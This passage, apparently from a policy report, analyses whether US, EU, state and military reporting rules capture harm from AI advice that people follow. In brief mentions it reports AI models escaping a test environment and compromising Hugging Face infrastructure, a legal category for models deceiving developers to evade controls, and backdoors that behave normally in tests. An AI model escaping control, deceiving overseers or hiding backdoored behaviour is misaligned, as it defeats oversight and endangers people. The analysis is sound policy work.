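One practical argument for leaving warning systems out of the order is the number of reports they could generate. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year, and many ordinary cars have warning systems. In May 2026 it decided to keep the order unchanged. Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, so it rejected a suggestion to drop them. It also declined to require reports of near misses, which would have increased the burden on companies. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance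 to comment on its scope.

Like MAUDE, the crash reports cannot be used to calculate rates, because companies do not have to say how far their cars have travelled. NHTSA also reports that companies sometimes misclassified Level 2 systems as higher-level ones, or the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct the data.

### Events at nuclear plants

The operator of an American nuclear plant, known as the licensee, must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a written report within 60 days of discovering certain events (title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.73). The details here predate the wholesale revision of the commission's regulations that President Trump ordered in May 2025.

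Reportable events at a nuclear plant include an unplanned reactor shutdown by the protection system, operation outside the plant's licence limits, and any condition that could have prevented a vital safety system from working. The cause may be a broken part, a poor procedure, a design mistake or a person's error. Where human performance was a root cause, the licensee must explain the causes and circumstances, including why the operators acted as they did. This suits machine advice better than a form with a box for "human error".

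The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why those circumstances matter. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control panel light for the valve had gone out, so the operators thought the valve was closed. The light had worked as its designers intended, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Under the present rule, the shutdown and the use of emergency cooling would each trigger a report, and the explanation should cover the light as well as the operators.

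A misleading indication does not by itself require a report. If an operator notices that a display is wrong and ignores the reading, the licensee usually does not have to report it under section 50.73 unless the fault threatened a safety function or breached the plant's limits. Plants must also notify the commission quickly if they lose a large share of their control room indications, but this rule covers missing information better than plausible but wrong information. Less serious problems go into the plant's own corrective action programme, which the commission's inspectors can examine.

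The reporting rule does not mention AI. Suppose a model recommends postponing maintenance on a safety pump, the engineers agree, and the pump later fails a test. The licensee may not have to report the failure if a second pump was available, but must report it if the first pump had been out of order for longer than the licence allows. Good investigators would then ask why the engineers had postponed the work, and so find the model's recommendation.

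AI might also advise the people who assess a plant's safety from documents. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, considers tools that help a regulator's reviewers by summarising technical documents or checking them against requirements. If a tool misses a flaw and the reviewer is reassured because the tool flagged nothing, there is no immediate event at the plant. The flaw may become reportable if the licensee discovers it later, but the licensee would not know that a tool had helped the regulator to miss it.

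Stein finds that existing nuclear guidance on human factors covers how regulators evaluate automation at plants, and needs to be extended to their own use of AI. Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion on the most important findings before seeing the AI's output. Stein also suggests tracking how often reviewers accept or change the AI's conclusions, and planting errors to see whether reviewers notice them. These measures could detect over-reliance before it led to an event. They are precautionary, since regulators have made only limited use of AI in these reviews and there is little direct evidence of harm.

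The rules in the three fields compare as follows:

| Reporting rule | Trigger | Who must report | Coverage of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Death or serious injury in which a device may have been a factor; for manufacturers, also dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | Covers wrong advice and user error, but not software outside the device definition |
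| EU medical devices | Incident that directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to serious harm | Manufacturers, and clinicians in some countries | Covers harm from decisions based on a device's information, but a model that performs as expected may not fit |
| US automated vehicles | Listed crash with a Level 2 to 5 system engaged in the previous 30 seconds | Manufacturers and operators named by NHTSA | Does not cover systems that only warn |
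| US nuclear plants | Listed plant event, whatever the cause | The plant's licensee | Covers advice only if it contributes to a listed event |

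## Do laws written for AI require reports about systems that only recommend?

The European Union's AI Act requires some reports about AI advice, because its definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly. However, the Act's main reporting duty will not cover any systems until December 2027. Even then, it will not cover injuries from medical devices, the AI tools that pilots and air traffic controllers use, or systems used exclusively for military purposes. California and New York have passed laws that require reports from developers of the largest AI models, but these laws concern catastrophic risks and would rarely apply when a person follows bad advice.

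Most of the safety rules in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I. It can also have an intended use listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit or setting the order in which emergency services answer calls.

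A system can be high-risk without making decisions. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) gives the example of recruitment software that only supports a human recruiter.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops or markets the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In a hospital, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is the hospital.

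### The definition of a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning" involving AI counts as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

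In September 2025 the European Commission issued draft guidance on how to apply this definition, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, and it appears not to have published a final version. Under the draft, an incident is a cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it.

The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person's decision comes between the system's output and the harm. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly and a doctor chooses the wrong treatment as a result, which is an error of commission. In another, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find, which is an error of omission. The law firm Freshfields also concludes in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) that an output can require a report even if it contributes to harm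 only through a human decision.

The words "leads to" exclude near misses. If the physician notices the mistake in the image analysis and treats the patient correctly, nobody has to report it under the Act.

The Act does not define "incident", so it is less clear whether a working model's bad advice counts as an "incident or malfunctioning". The draft guidance defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to match the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. It also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A provider could therefore argue that a model that errs in 3% of cases, the rate stated in its documentation, has neither malfunctioned nor deviated from its planned performance.

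The Commission's examples, however, suggest that the definition also covers errors by systems that are not broken. It lists "misclassifications" among incidents and malfunctions, and neither the misread image nor the patient wrongly classified as low risk involves a broken system. On that reading, the definition would cover both the blood-thinner dose that was wrong because a laboratory link failed and the one that was too high because the model had seen few similar patients.

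Companies have widely criticised other vague terms in the definition (DLA Piper, 2025), and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions how authorities can apply the threshold for a "serious" incident uniformly. The draft partly clarifies the threshold by counting any harm to health that puts a person in hospital or prolongs their stay. It is less consistent on fundamental rights. Its examples of indirect harm include a single person refused a loan because of a wrong credit score, but elsewhere it limits reportable breaches of rights to significant ones on a large scale.

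### When the user makes the mistake

The draft guidance also contains an exception that could exclude many cases of bad advice from reporting. Indirect harm counts only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident was not due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider could argue that a physician who accepted an obviously excessive dose made an unexpected error.

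Article 14 of the Act makes that argument difficult, because a provider that has to design for over-reliance can hardly call it unexpected. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, among other things, interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on it. It calls this tendency automation bias and mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

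Article 14 does not make automation bias itself reportable. If a hospital discovered that its physicians accept every recommendation without reading it, it would have no duty to report this under Article 73 unless it led to one of the listed harms. The remedy in Article 14 may also be weak, since teaching students about automation bias in Skitka's experiment reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

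The exception might still exclude the case of the physician who mistook a daily total for a single dose. The mistake was probably foreseeable if the screen made it easy to make. If the screen was clear and the physician was tired, the provider has a better argument that the mistake was unforeseeable. The provider makes the first assessment and has an interest in blaming the user.

### From a fire service to the authorities

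Suppose that in 2028 a regional fire service uses a newly bought AI system to rank emergency calls. The system ranks a kitchen fire below a flooded road because the caller sounded calm. The dispatcher accepts the ranking, the fire engine arrives late and a resident dies. Annex III lists ranking emergency calls as a use, so the system is high-risk.

The fire service is the deployer. Once it identifies the death as a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities that supervise AI products. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the fire service takes over the provider's duties.

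The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, if someone dies, the provider must report as soon as it establishes or suspects that the system caused the death, and within 10 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents, but two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for breaches that harm people's collective interests in several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

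The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule is particularly useful for a trained model, because an update could make it impossible to reproduce the bad ranking. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

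Whether anyone reports the death under the Act depends on the fire service connecting it with the ranking. The Act does not personally require the dispatcher, who knows most about what happened, to report, whereas European aviation law requires individual pilots and controllers to do so. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so an investigator who suspects the ranking should be able to find it in the logs.

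### The dates that apply after the 2026 changes

The duties in the fire service example do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed much of the Act. The EU said it did this because of delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

| Part of the AI Act | Date it applies from |
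|---|---|
| Incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Incident reporting by providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 August 2026, but with no effect until the classification rules apply |
| Classification, human oversight and deployers' duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

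On the most natural reading, no provider has to report under Article 73 in December 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone that article, which binds only providers of high-risk systems, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet.

Many systems will be exempt from the duty for longer, because the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model without triggering the rules. A private company that buys a call-ranking system in November 2027 and never changes it may therefore have no duty to report incidents. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

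Trained models may lose this exemption sooner than other products because their providers often update them. The EU has not made clear how much retraining counts as a significant change in design.

### Preparatory tasks and general assistants

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a use listed in Annex III but pose no significant risk. The system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and it must do one of four things:

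- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

Most systems that recommend something should fail this test, since a recommendation is meant to influence a decision. Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission reads the exemptions narrowly and would not apply them where several parts of a larger system together materially influence an individual decision. A provider therefore could not qualify for an exemption by splitting one advisory system into several smaller tools.

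The harder cases are systems that select or organise information. WSGR Data Advisor's example of an exempt system is one that organises CV information so that recruiters can search it. Suppose the fire service instead buys software that only summarises calls, which the provider classifies as a preparatory task. The software recommends nothing, but it determines what the dispatcher knows about a call. One summary omits the caller's remark that a child is upstairs, and the dispatcher sends the engine elsewhere.

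If the provider was right to claim the exemption, Article 73 does not apply to the child's death. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies, before anyone uses the product, though it has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. An authority can ask for the assessment and disagree with it, but without an incident report it may have no reason to ask.

The exemption applies only to Annex III. For a product covered by Annex I, an AI component's classification depends on whether it is a safety component. Under the Omnibus, a component used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's draft guidelines list monitoring and detection as safety functions, so a component that only warns of a worn part could be a safety component. They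 also treat false negatives and false positives as possible failures.

General-purpose assistants, such as the chatbots that physicians consulted in the diagnostic trials, are harder to classify because their providers offer them for almost anything. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat such an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses that are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. Taken literally, this would cover many popular assistants. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

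### Where other EU law takes over

Article 73 of the AI Act requires much less when another law already imposes a reporting duty, so that companies do not have to report the same event twice. For medical devices, it requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and they report injuries under device law. The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems who have equivalent reporting duties under other laws.

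For medical devices, the limit excludes the cases that the Commission uses to explain indirect harm. Software that analyses medical images is normally a device in Europe, so reports of the patient's injury, and of the brain bleed in the dosing case, would go to the device authorities. But bad advice from a model that performs as expected may not count as an incident under device law. The AI Act's definition appears to cover that advice, but device law takes precedence even if it does not cover the advice.

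The Commission takes a similar approach to critical infrastructure. Operators of electricity, water and other essential services must already report serious disruptions under two EU directives, one on cybersecurity and one on the resilience of critical services. Under the draft guidance, incidents involving AI systems in these sectors need to be reported under Article 73 only if they breach fundamental rights, for example if a system repeatedly cuts power to low-income areas first.

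That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act, which reduces reporting for "providers" that have equivalent duties. The two directives place their duties mainly on the operator of the service. Suppose an AI system recommends shutting down the wrong power line during a storm, the control room agrees, and the grid suffers damage that will take years to repair. The electricity company reports the disruption, but its report might not mention the recommendation. The software company that sold it the system may have no equivalent duty, yet on the Commission's reading it would not have to report under the AI Act either.

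Elsewhere in the same draft, the Commission suggests that an irreversible disruption reported under the cybersecurity directive should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act. Unless the final guidance settles this, providers could reasonably disagree about whether a given power cut counts as a serious incident.

### Aviation and machinery

Under Article 2(2) of the Act, most of its rules, including Article 73, do not apply to AI connected with products in Section B of Annex I. These products include cars, trains, marine equipment and some aviation products. The EU already had detailed approval systems for them and chose to add AI requirements to those systems instead of applying the Act directly.

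The entry for the main civil aviation regulation refers only to the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment. AI in a drone can therefore be high-risk and still be exempt from Article 73. AI that advises an airliner's pilots does not seem to fall within the entry.

The air traffic controller's conflict-prediction tool does not appear to fall under Annex III either. The annex covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not mention air traffic. If the tool recommends a descent into the path of another aircraft, any duty to report comes from the aviation lists. The Act does cover an airline's recruitment software, as it does any other employer's.

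The Omnibus keeps this arrangement. When the Commission makes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight but not incident reporting. The EU moved industrial machinery to Section B as well, but required the Commission to carry the reporting duty over into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

The difference is reasonable because aviation already has a broad reporting system and machinery does not. But the aviation databases have no mandatory field for machine advice, and the difference means that nobody has to add one.

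### Military and dual-use systems

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. The Act's preamble gives two reasons: national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in military operations.

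The Act can cover a dual-use system's civilian use but not its military use. Suppose a company sells software that ranks damaged buildings from aerial images. A civilian rescue service uses it after an earthquake to decide where to send crews first, and an army uses it to choose targets. If a bad ranking sends the rescuers to an empty building while people die in another, the deaths are a serious incident under the Act, but no report is required when the army strikes an occupied building because of a bad ranking.

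The preamble adds that a system built for the military comes under the Act if someone uses it, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian or law enforcement purposes, for example if an army lent its software to the rescue service. But an army's use of a civilian product for a military purpose does not come under the Act, so the provider may learn about failures in the civilian service but not about the same failures in the army.

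### General-purpose models

One reporting duty in the AI Act already applies. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This could cover a death that follows a chatbot's medical advice. But the provider may never hear about the death, because Article 55 does not require a physician who consults a chatbot to tell the provider what happened to the patient.

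*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) examines a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models, acting by themselves, escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. Bad advice is harder for a provider to detect than an escape, because a harmful recommendation can look like any other answer in the provider's logs.

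### California and New York

The two American state laws apply mainly to developers of "frontier" models, which California defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

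The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), resulting in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

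A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single event. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

A wrong blood-thinner dose does not fit any of these categories. Sixty deaths from the same wrong dose in different hospitals would not fit either, even if someone treated them as a single event, because giving a physician bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct. The law does cover advice on making weapons, but there the danger comes from correct advice. Cyberattacks and other crimes fall outside the definition if there was meaningful human oversight, whereas the AI Act can cover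 harm even when a human decision comes between the system and the harm. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it follows California's definitions closely but gives developers 72 hours to report. Neither law requires a hospital, fire service or other user to report anything.

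| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers must inform them and the authorities | Developers of frontier models |
| Harm needed | One death or serious injury can be enough | Usually catastrophic; any death or injury for stolen weights or loss of control |
| Wrong advice that a person follows | Covered if it leads to listed harm and no exemption applies | Generally not covered |
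| Near misses | Not covered | Only certain cases of deception by a model |

The narrow scope of the state laws is defensible. Their sponsors wanted early notice of rare disasters, and a state emergency office could do little with thousands of reports about medication errors. But a reporting system limited to anticipated disasters may miss new kinds of harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that reporting after deployment is more important because models can develop unexpected capabilities after release and cause types of incident that nobody anticipated.

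### Should reports affect liability?

Michael Chatzipanagiotis, a specialist in air law, argues that AI law should separate reporting from liability, as aviation does. In aviation, accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts, and European law protects the people who report incidents.

The AI Act has no comparable separation. In its draft guidance, the Commission describes the reporting duty as both an early warning system and a way of holding providers accountable. The authority that receives a report can order the provider to correct its product or take it off the market. A provider must report once it considers it reasonably likely that there is a link between its system and the harm, and an injured person's lawyer would want to prove the same link.

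This gives the provider a reason to conclude that the link is unlikely. That is easy to do when a system only advises, because there is always a person to blame. The provider can argue that the dispatcher should have questioned the ranking, or that the physician made an unexpected error. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives providers more reason to reach this conclusion. It treats software as a product, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If reports could not affect liability, providers would have less to lose by reporting doubtful cases.

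The best reply is that aviation's protection for reports would have a different effect in AI law. In aviation, it mainly protects pilots, controllers and mechanics who report honest mistakes, and does not free airlines or manufacturers from paying for the harm they cause. International law also requires airlines to compensate injured passengers up to a set limit without proof of fault, so victims depend less on the investigation. Without the provider's report, a patient injured by a wrong dose may have no evidence that software recommended it, so keeping the report out of court could protect the company at the patient's expense.

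This reply is convincing about companies but not about the people who use their systems. A dispatcher who admits to accepting rankings without reading them provides information that no log contains, and may lose their job for it. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but accepting a bad recommendation may not be a breach.

Under the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This gives companies some protection, but it does not stop a claimant from using the facts in the report. A more useful compromise would protect the dispatcher's account from use in disciplinary proceedings while leaving the system's logs and the provider's test results available to the courts.

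## What must armed forces report when machine advice contributes to harm?

In the United States, the armed forces' duties depend mostly on who was harmed. If bad advice from a machine leads them to kill their own or allied soldiers, they must report it as a mishap. If it leads them to kill local civilians, the command running the operation must assess what happened. A separate duty covers possible violations of the law of war, whoever the victims are. All of these duties can apply when harm follows an AI system's recommendation, but none requires a record that the system made one.

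Most of these rules are internal policies of the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War.

### Mishaps

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), usually known as Instruction 6055.07, defines a mishap as an unplanned event that causes injury, illness or damage, including harm to outsiders caused by the department's activities. If the harm or damage was unintended, the event is a mishap whatever the cause. For example, if a convoy drives into a river on a route planner's advice, that is a mishap even if the software met its specification.

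The harm determines the class of the mishap:

| Class | Harm to people | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death or permanent total disability | $2 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft (smaller drones excepted) |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people admitted to hospital | $500,000 to $2 million |
| C | At least one day off work after the day of the injury | $50,000 to $500,000 |
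| D | Any other recordable injury or illness | $20,000 to $50,000 |

These amounts come from the text as amended in June 2019, and the department slightly raised them later that year. The services must investigate every mishap in Classes A to C and work-related ones in Class D.

The instruction leaves the reporting of near misses to each service's own rules. For example, if a route planner directs a driver into a river, and the driver sees the river in time and ignores the advice, the driver has no department-wide duty to report the bad route.

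Twenty-one kinds of event are exempt, including harm "by direct action of an enemy". This exemption keeps ordinary combat losses out of the safety system, but it also covers manoeuvres in response to "a perceived hostile threat". For example, a helicopter's warning system might misidentify a reflection as a missile and signal the crew to turn hard, causing the helicopter to hit a power line. Read literally, the exemption would apply, even though there was no enemy and the alarm was false. The service would very probably investigate the loss anyway, but this instruction might not oblige it to.

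Sabotage is exempt too. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an adversary could corrupt a model's training data in ways that are hard to detect, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but fails under conditions the adversary chose. An accident caused this way might be exempt, but no one could know until investigators had examined the model.

Every mishap record must include a category, such as aviation or weapons, and data on human error coded from a shared list of human factors. The instruction does not require a field for machine advice. The list the services use has a code for an automated system that creates an unsafe situation, which would suit some cases, but the code does not show whether the system gave a recommendation or whether anyone followed it.

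After a Class A or B mishap involving a weapon or an information system, the office that manages the system must analyse the hazards that contributed and recommend changes, especially ones that reduce human error. An AI decision-support system is an information system, so its managers could have to explain why its screen misled someone, but only if the investigators realise that the system was involved.

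### Friendly fire

The exemption for enemy action does not cover suspected friendly fire, in which forces fighting an enemy, or what they think is an enemy, mistakenly kill or wound people on their own side. The definition includes allied troops, government employees, contractors and aid workers operating with American forces, but not local civilians. It also includes damage to friendly military property, even if nobody is hurt.

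The service must send a notice within 48 hours describing the operation, the casualties and the causes. The combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of operations in a region such as the Middle East, must then order a legal investigation. There must also be a safety investigation, normally conducted by the service that suffered the greatest loss.

The 48-hour notice has a space for "causal factors", where an officer could mention a wrong recommendation, but few people will know after two days that a model misidentified a vehicle. The instruction also requires these notices to go to US Joint Forces Command, which was supposed to keep a database of the causes of friendly fire. The department closed that command in 2011, but the instruction, as amended in 2019, still names it.

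### What safety privilege protects

A soldier who admits to approving a machine's recommendations without reading them could be punished, like the fire dispatcher. The American military addresses this with safety privilege, which keeps the statements witnesses give safety investigators, and the investigators' own deliberations, out of disciplinary and legal proceedings.

It separates two investigations of the same event. The safety investigation exists only to prevent another mishap. The legal investigation collects evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public release. Nobody may serve on both. Safety investigators may promise a witness confidentiality in aviation and friendly fire cases, and in mishaps involving complex systems. The promise must be explicit and documented, and investigators may not give it routinely to every witness. It covers only what the witness tells the safety investigators.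 If the witness repeats an admission to the legal investigators, they can use it.

Factual material is not privileged. Safety investigators must pass it to the other investigators, and raw flight recorder data is generally releasable. An AI system's logs would presumably also count as factual, though many would be classified. This arrangement comes close to protecting the dispatcher's account while leaving the logs available to a court.

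However, the privilege also covers the investigators' analysis, conclusions and recommendations, so the most useful part of a report may reach few people. In Congress, the chair and the senior opposition member of each armed services committee can ask for a briefing and read the relevant parts, but may not share them with other members. The company that built the system can see some privileged material if it signs an agreement, but may use it only for its contract with the department. Suppose an investigation found that a model misreads partly collapsed buildings. The company would know about the weakness but might be unable to warn a civilian rescue service that had bought the same model.

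The service's safety centre can release a version with identifying details removed, and the findings are then no longer privileged. It may not do so if the mishap is too well known to disguise, as the worst ones are likely to be.

### Possible violations of the law of war

The law of war limits what forces may attack and requires them to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Under U.S. Department of Defense Directive 2311.01, members of the armed forces, civilian staff and contractors must report possible violations through the chain of command. According to VanLandingham's *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)* (2022), the department first issued the directive in 1974 in response to atrocities by American troops in Vietnam, such as the My Lai massacre. The department's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* lists the July 2020 version.

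An incident is reportable when a commander or another responsible official determines, from credible information, that it may have involved a violation. Civilian deaths alone do not make an incident reportable. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the information reasonably available to the people who ordered it, so a commander who makes reasonable checks and then relies on a plausible but wrong recommendation has probably not broken the law. This reporting channel is therefore less likely to record bad advice the more convincing it was.

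Careless reliance is different because someone could reasonably ask whether the people involved took feasible precautions, for example if an analyst approved a hundred targets in an hour, or a commander ignored pictures of children at the site because the system gave a high confidence score. But the report would be about their conduct. The directive has no standard field for the system's recommendation, so whether the recommendation is included depends on who writes the report.

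This channel also depends on each command knowing what to report. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that Africa Command's policy used outdated definitions of a reportable incident, so the command might not hear of every allegation or be able to pass it on as required. GAO also notes that the department has a process to protect people from reprisals for reporting.

### Civilian-harm assessments

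Of the three channels, civilian-harm assessment needs the least evidence to start. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (Instruction 3000.17, 2023) requires a combatant command to begin an assessment promptly when it has information that its operations may have killed or injured civilians, unless it opens an investigation instead. The information can come from soldiers, aid groups, journalists, social media or the public, and nobody has to suspect a mistake or a crime. Each combatant commander decides which reports of damage to civilian property to assess.

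A cell that includes specialists in intelligence, weapons and post-strike analysis first compares the time and place in the report with records of American operations. If it finds no operation that could be responsible, the command may end the assessment. Otherwise the cell, or another unit not directly involved, judges whether the operation "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. It estimates how many people were killed and injured and explains, as far as practicable, how the harm occurred. The commander or a delegate reviews the findings, and the command must reopen the case if new information could change them.

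The command then has to keep at least the following data, as far as practicable:

- the date, place and type of operation
- details such as the weapon used, a description of the target, and whether the attack was planned in advance or aimed at a target that had just appeared
- the units and platforms that took part
- the findings on casualties and, if assessed, property damage
- lessons learned and the actions that the commander ordered.

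The list does not include whether an AI system recommended the target or estimated the risk to civilians. The listed details are only examples, so a command could add a field for this. The instruction also requires measures against target misidentification caused by cognitive bias, such as having a separate team challenge the identification. Automation bias is a cognitive bias, so an assessor would have grounds to examine how the analyst used the AI system.

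The assessment begins only when harm may have occurred, so none is required if a military lawyer stops a strike because the recommended target is a school.

### What remains after the cuts

The department launched its civilian-harm programme in 2022. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025, before the war with Iran. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth overrode senior officers' advice to keep the programme, though later criticism may lead to a partial restoration. Members of Congress have warned that the department may be breaking the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*).

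An unreleased Pentagon report describes the damage to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains assessors and collects lessons from all the commands. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents, such as the February 2026 attack on a school in Minab, Iran.

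The department must still report civilian casualties to Congress each year despite cutting the programme, because a separate law requires it. In August 2026 it acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That count left out airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

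Instruction 3000.17 makes the commands, not the centre, responsible for the assessments, so the cuts to the centre do the most harm to comparing cases. Suppose three commands each bombed a building because the same model had mistaken a water tank for a fuel tank. Each command might treat its case as an isolated mistake, and the staff and database most likely to connect the three cases are largely gone.

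The centre has developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. If the assistant fails to match a family's report with the strike that killed their relatives, an assessor who trusts it could close the case, which would be an omission error. The centre's nine staff could manage this risk by regularly checking a sample of the rejected reports by hand, but they have little time for it.

### One strike through the three channels

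Suppose a targeting cell has an AI decision-support system like the one Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. The system puts a warehouse near the top of its list and labels it an ammunition store. An analyst selects it, a commander approves the strike after taking legal advice, and an aircraft destroys the building while eleven people are sleeping inside.

The mistake could have arisen in the same ways as the wrong dose of blood thinner. An image feed may have failed, and the system used a two-week-old picture without a warning. The system may have worked as specified, but its training data contained few warehouses like this one. Or it may have correctly estimated civilian harm for a small bomb, and the analyst thought the estimate applied to a larger one.

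If the eleven people were allied soldiers, the strike was friendly fire in all three versions. The service must send its notice within 48 hours, and both investigations must follow. The analyst may be able to speak to the safety investigators in confidence.

If they were local civilians, it is unclear whether the strike was a mishap, because the deaths were unintended but the destruction of the warehouse was intended. If the bomb's guidance had failed and sent it into the house next door, the outcome would clearly have been unintended. The mishap test is therefore easier to apply to a faulty bomb than to faulty advice. The civilian-harm instruction covers all three versions, and the command should begin an assessment as soon as it has information that civilians may have died. The record of that assessment would include the bomb, the aircraft and a description of the target, but might not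 mention the software that labelled the target.

The law-of-war channel is unlikely to apply if the analyst and the commander made reasonable checks, but it might apply if nobody looked at other pictures on the screen that showed families carrying bedding into the warehouse.

If the blood-thinner case happened in a military hospital, the patient's brain bleed would probably be exempt from Instruction 6055.07 in every version of the case. The instruction covers healthcare work but exempts bad reactions "resulting directly from the use of drugs" under a competent medical authority's direction, and a physician ordered the drug. The hospital would have to rely on the military health system's own patient-safety reporting.

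| Event after a wrong recommendation | Mishap report | Law-of-war report | Civilian-harm assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike kills allied soldiers | Required, as friendly fire | Only with credible information of a possible violation | Does not apply |
| Strike kills local civilians | Unclear | Only with credible information of a possible violation | Required |
| Someone spots the error and cancels the strike | Not required across the department | Does not apply | Does not apply |
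| Patient in a military hospital receives a harmful dose | Probably exempt | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The third row is the most serious omission for anyone trying to improve the system. A cancelled strike kills no one but can reveal the same weakness in a model as a completed one, and the people who noticed the error are available to explain how.

### Why the directive on autonomous weapons does not apply

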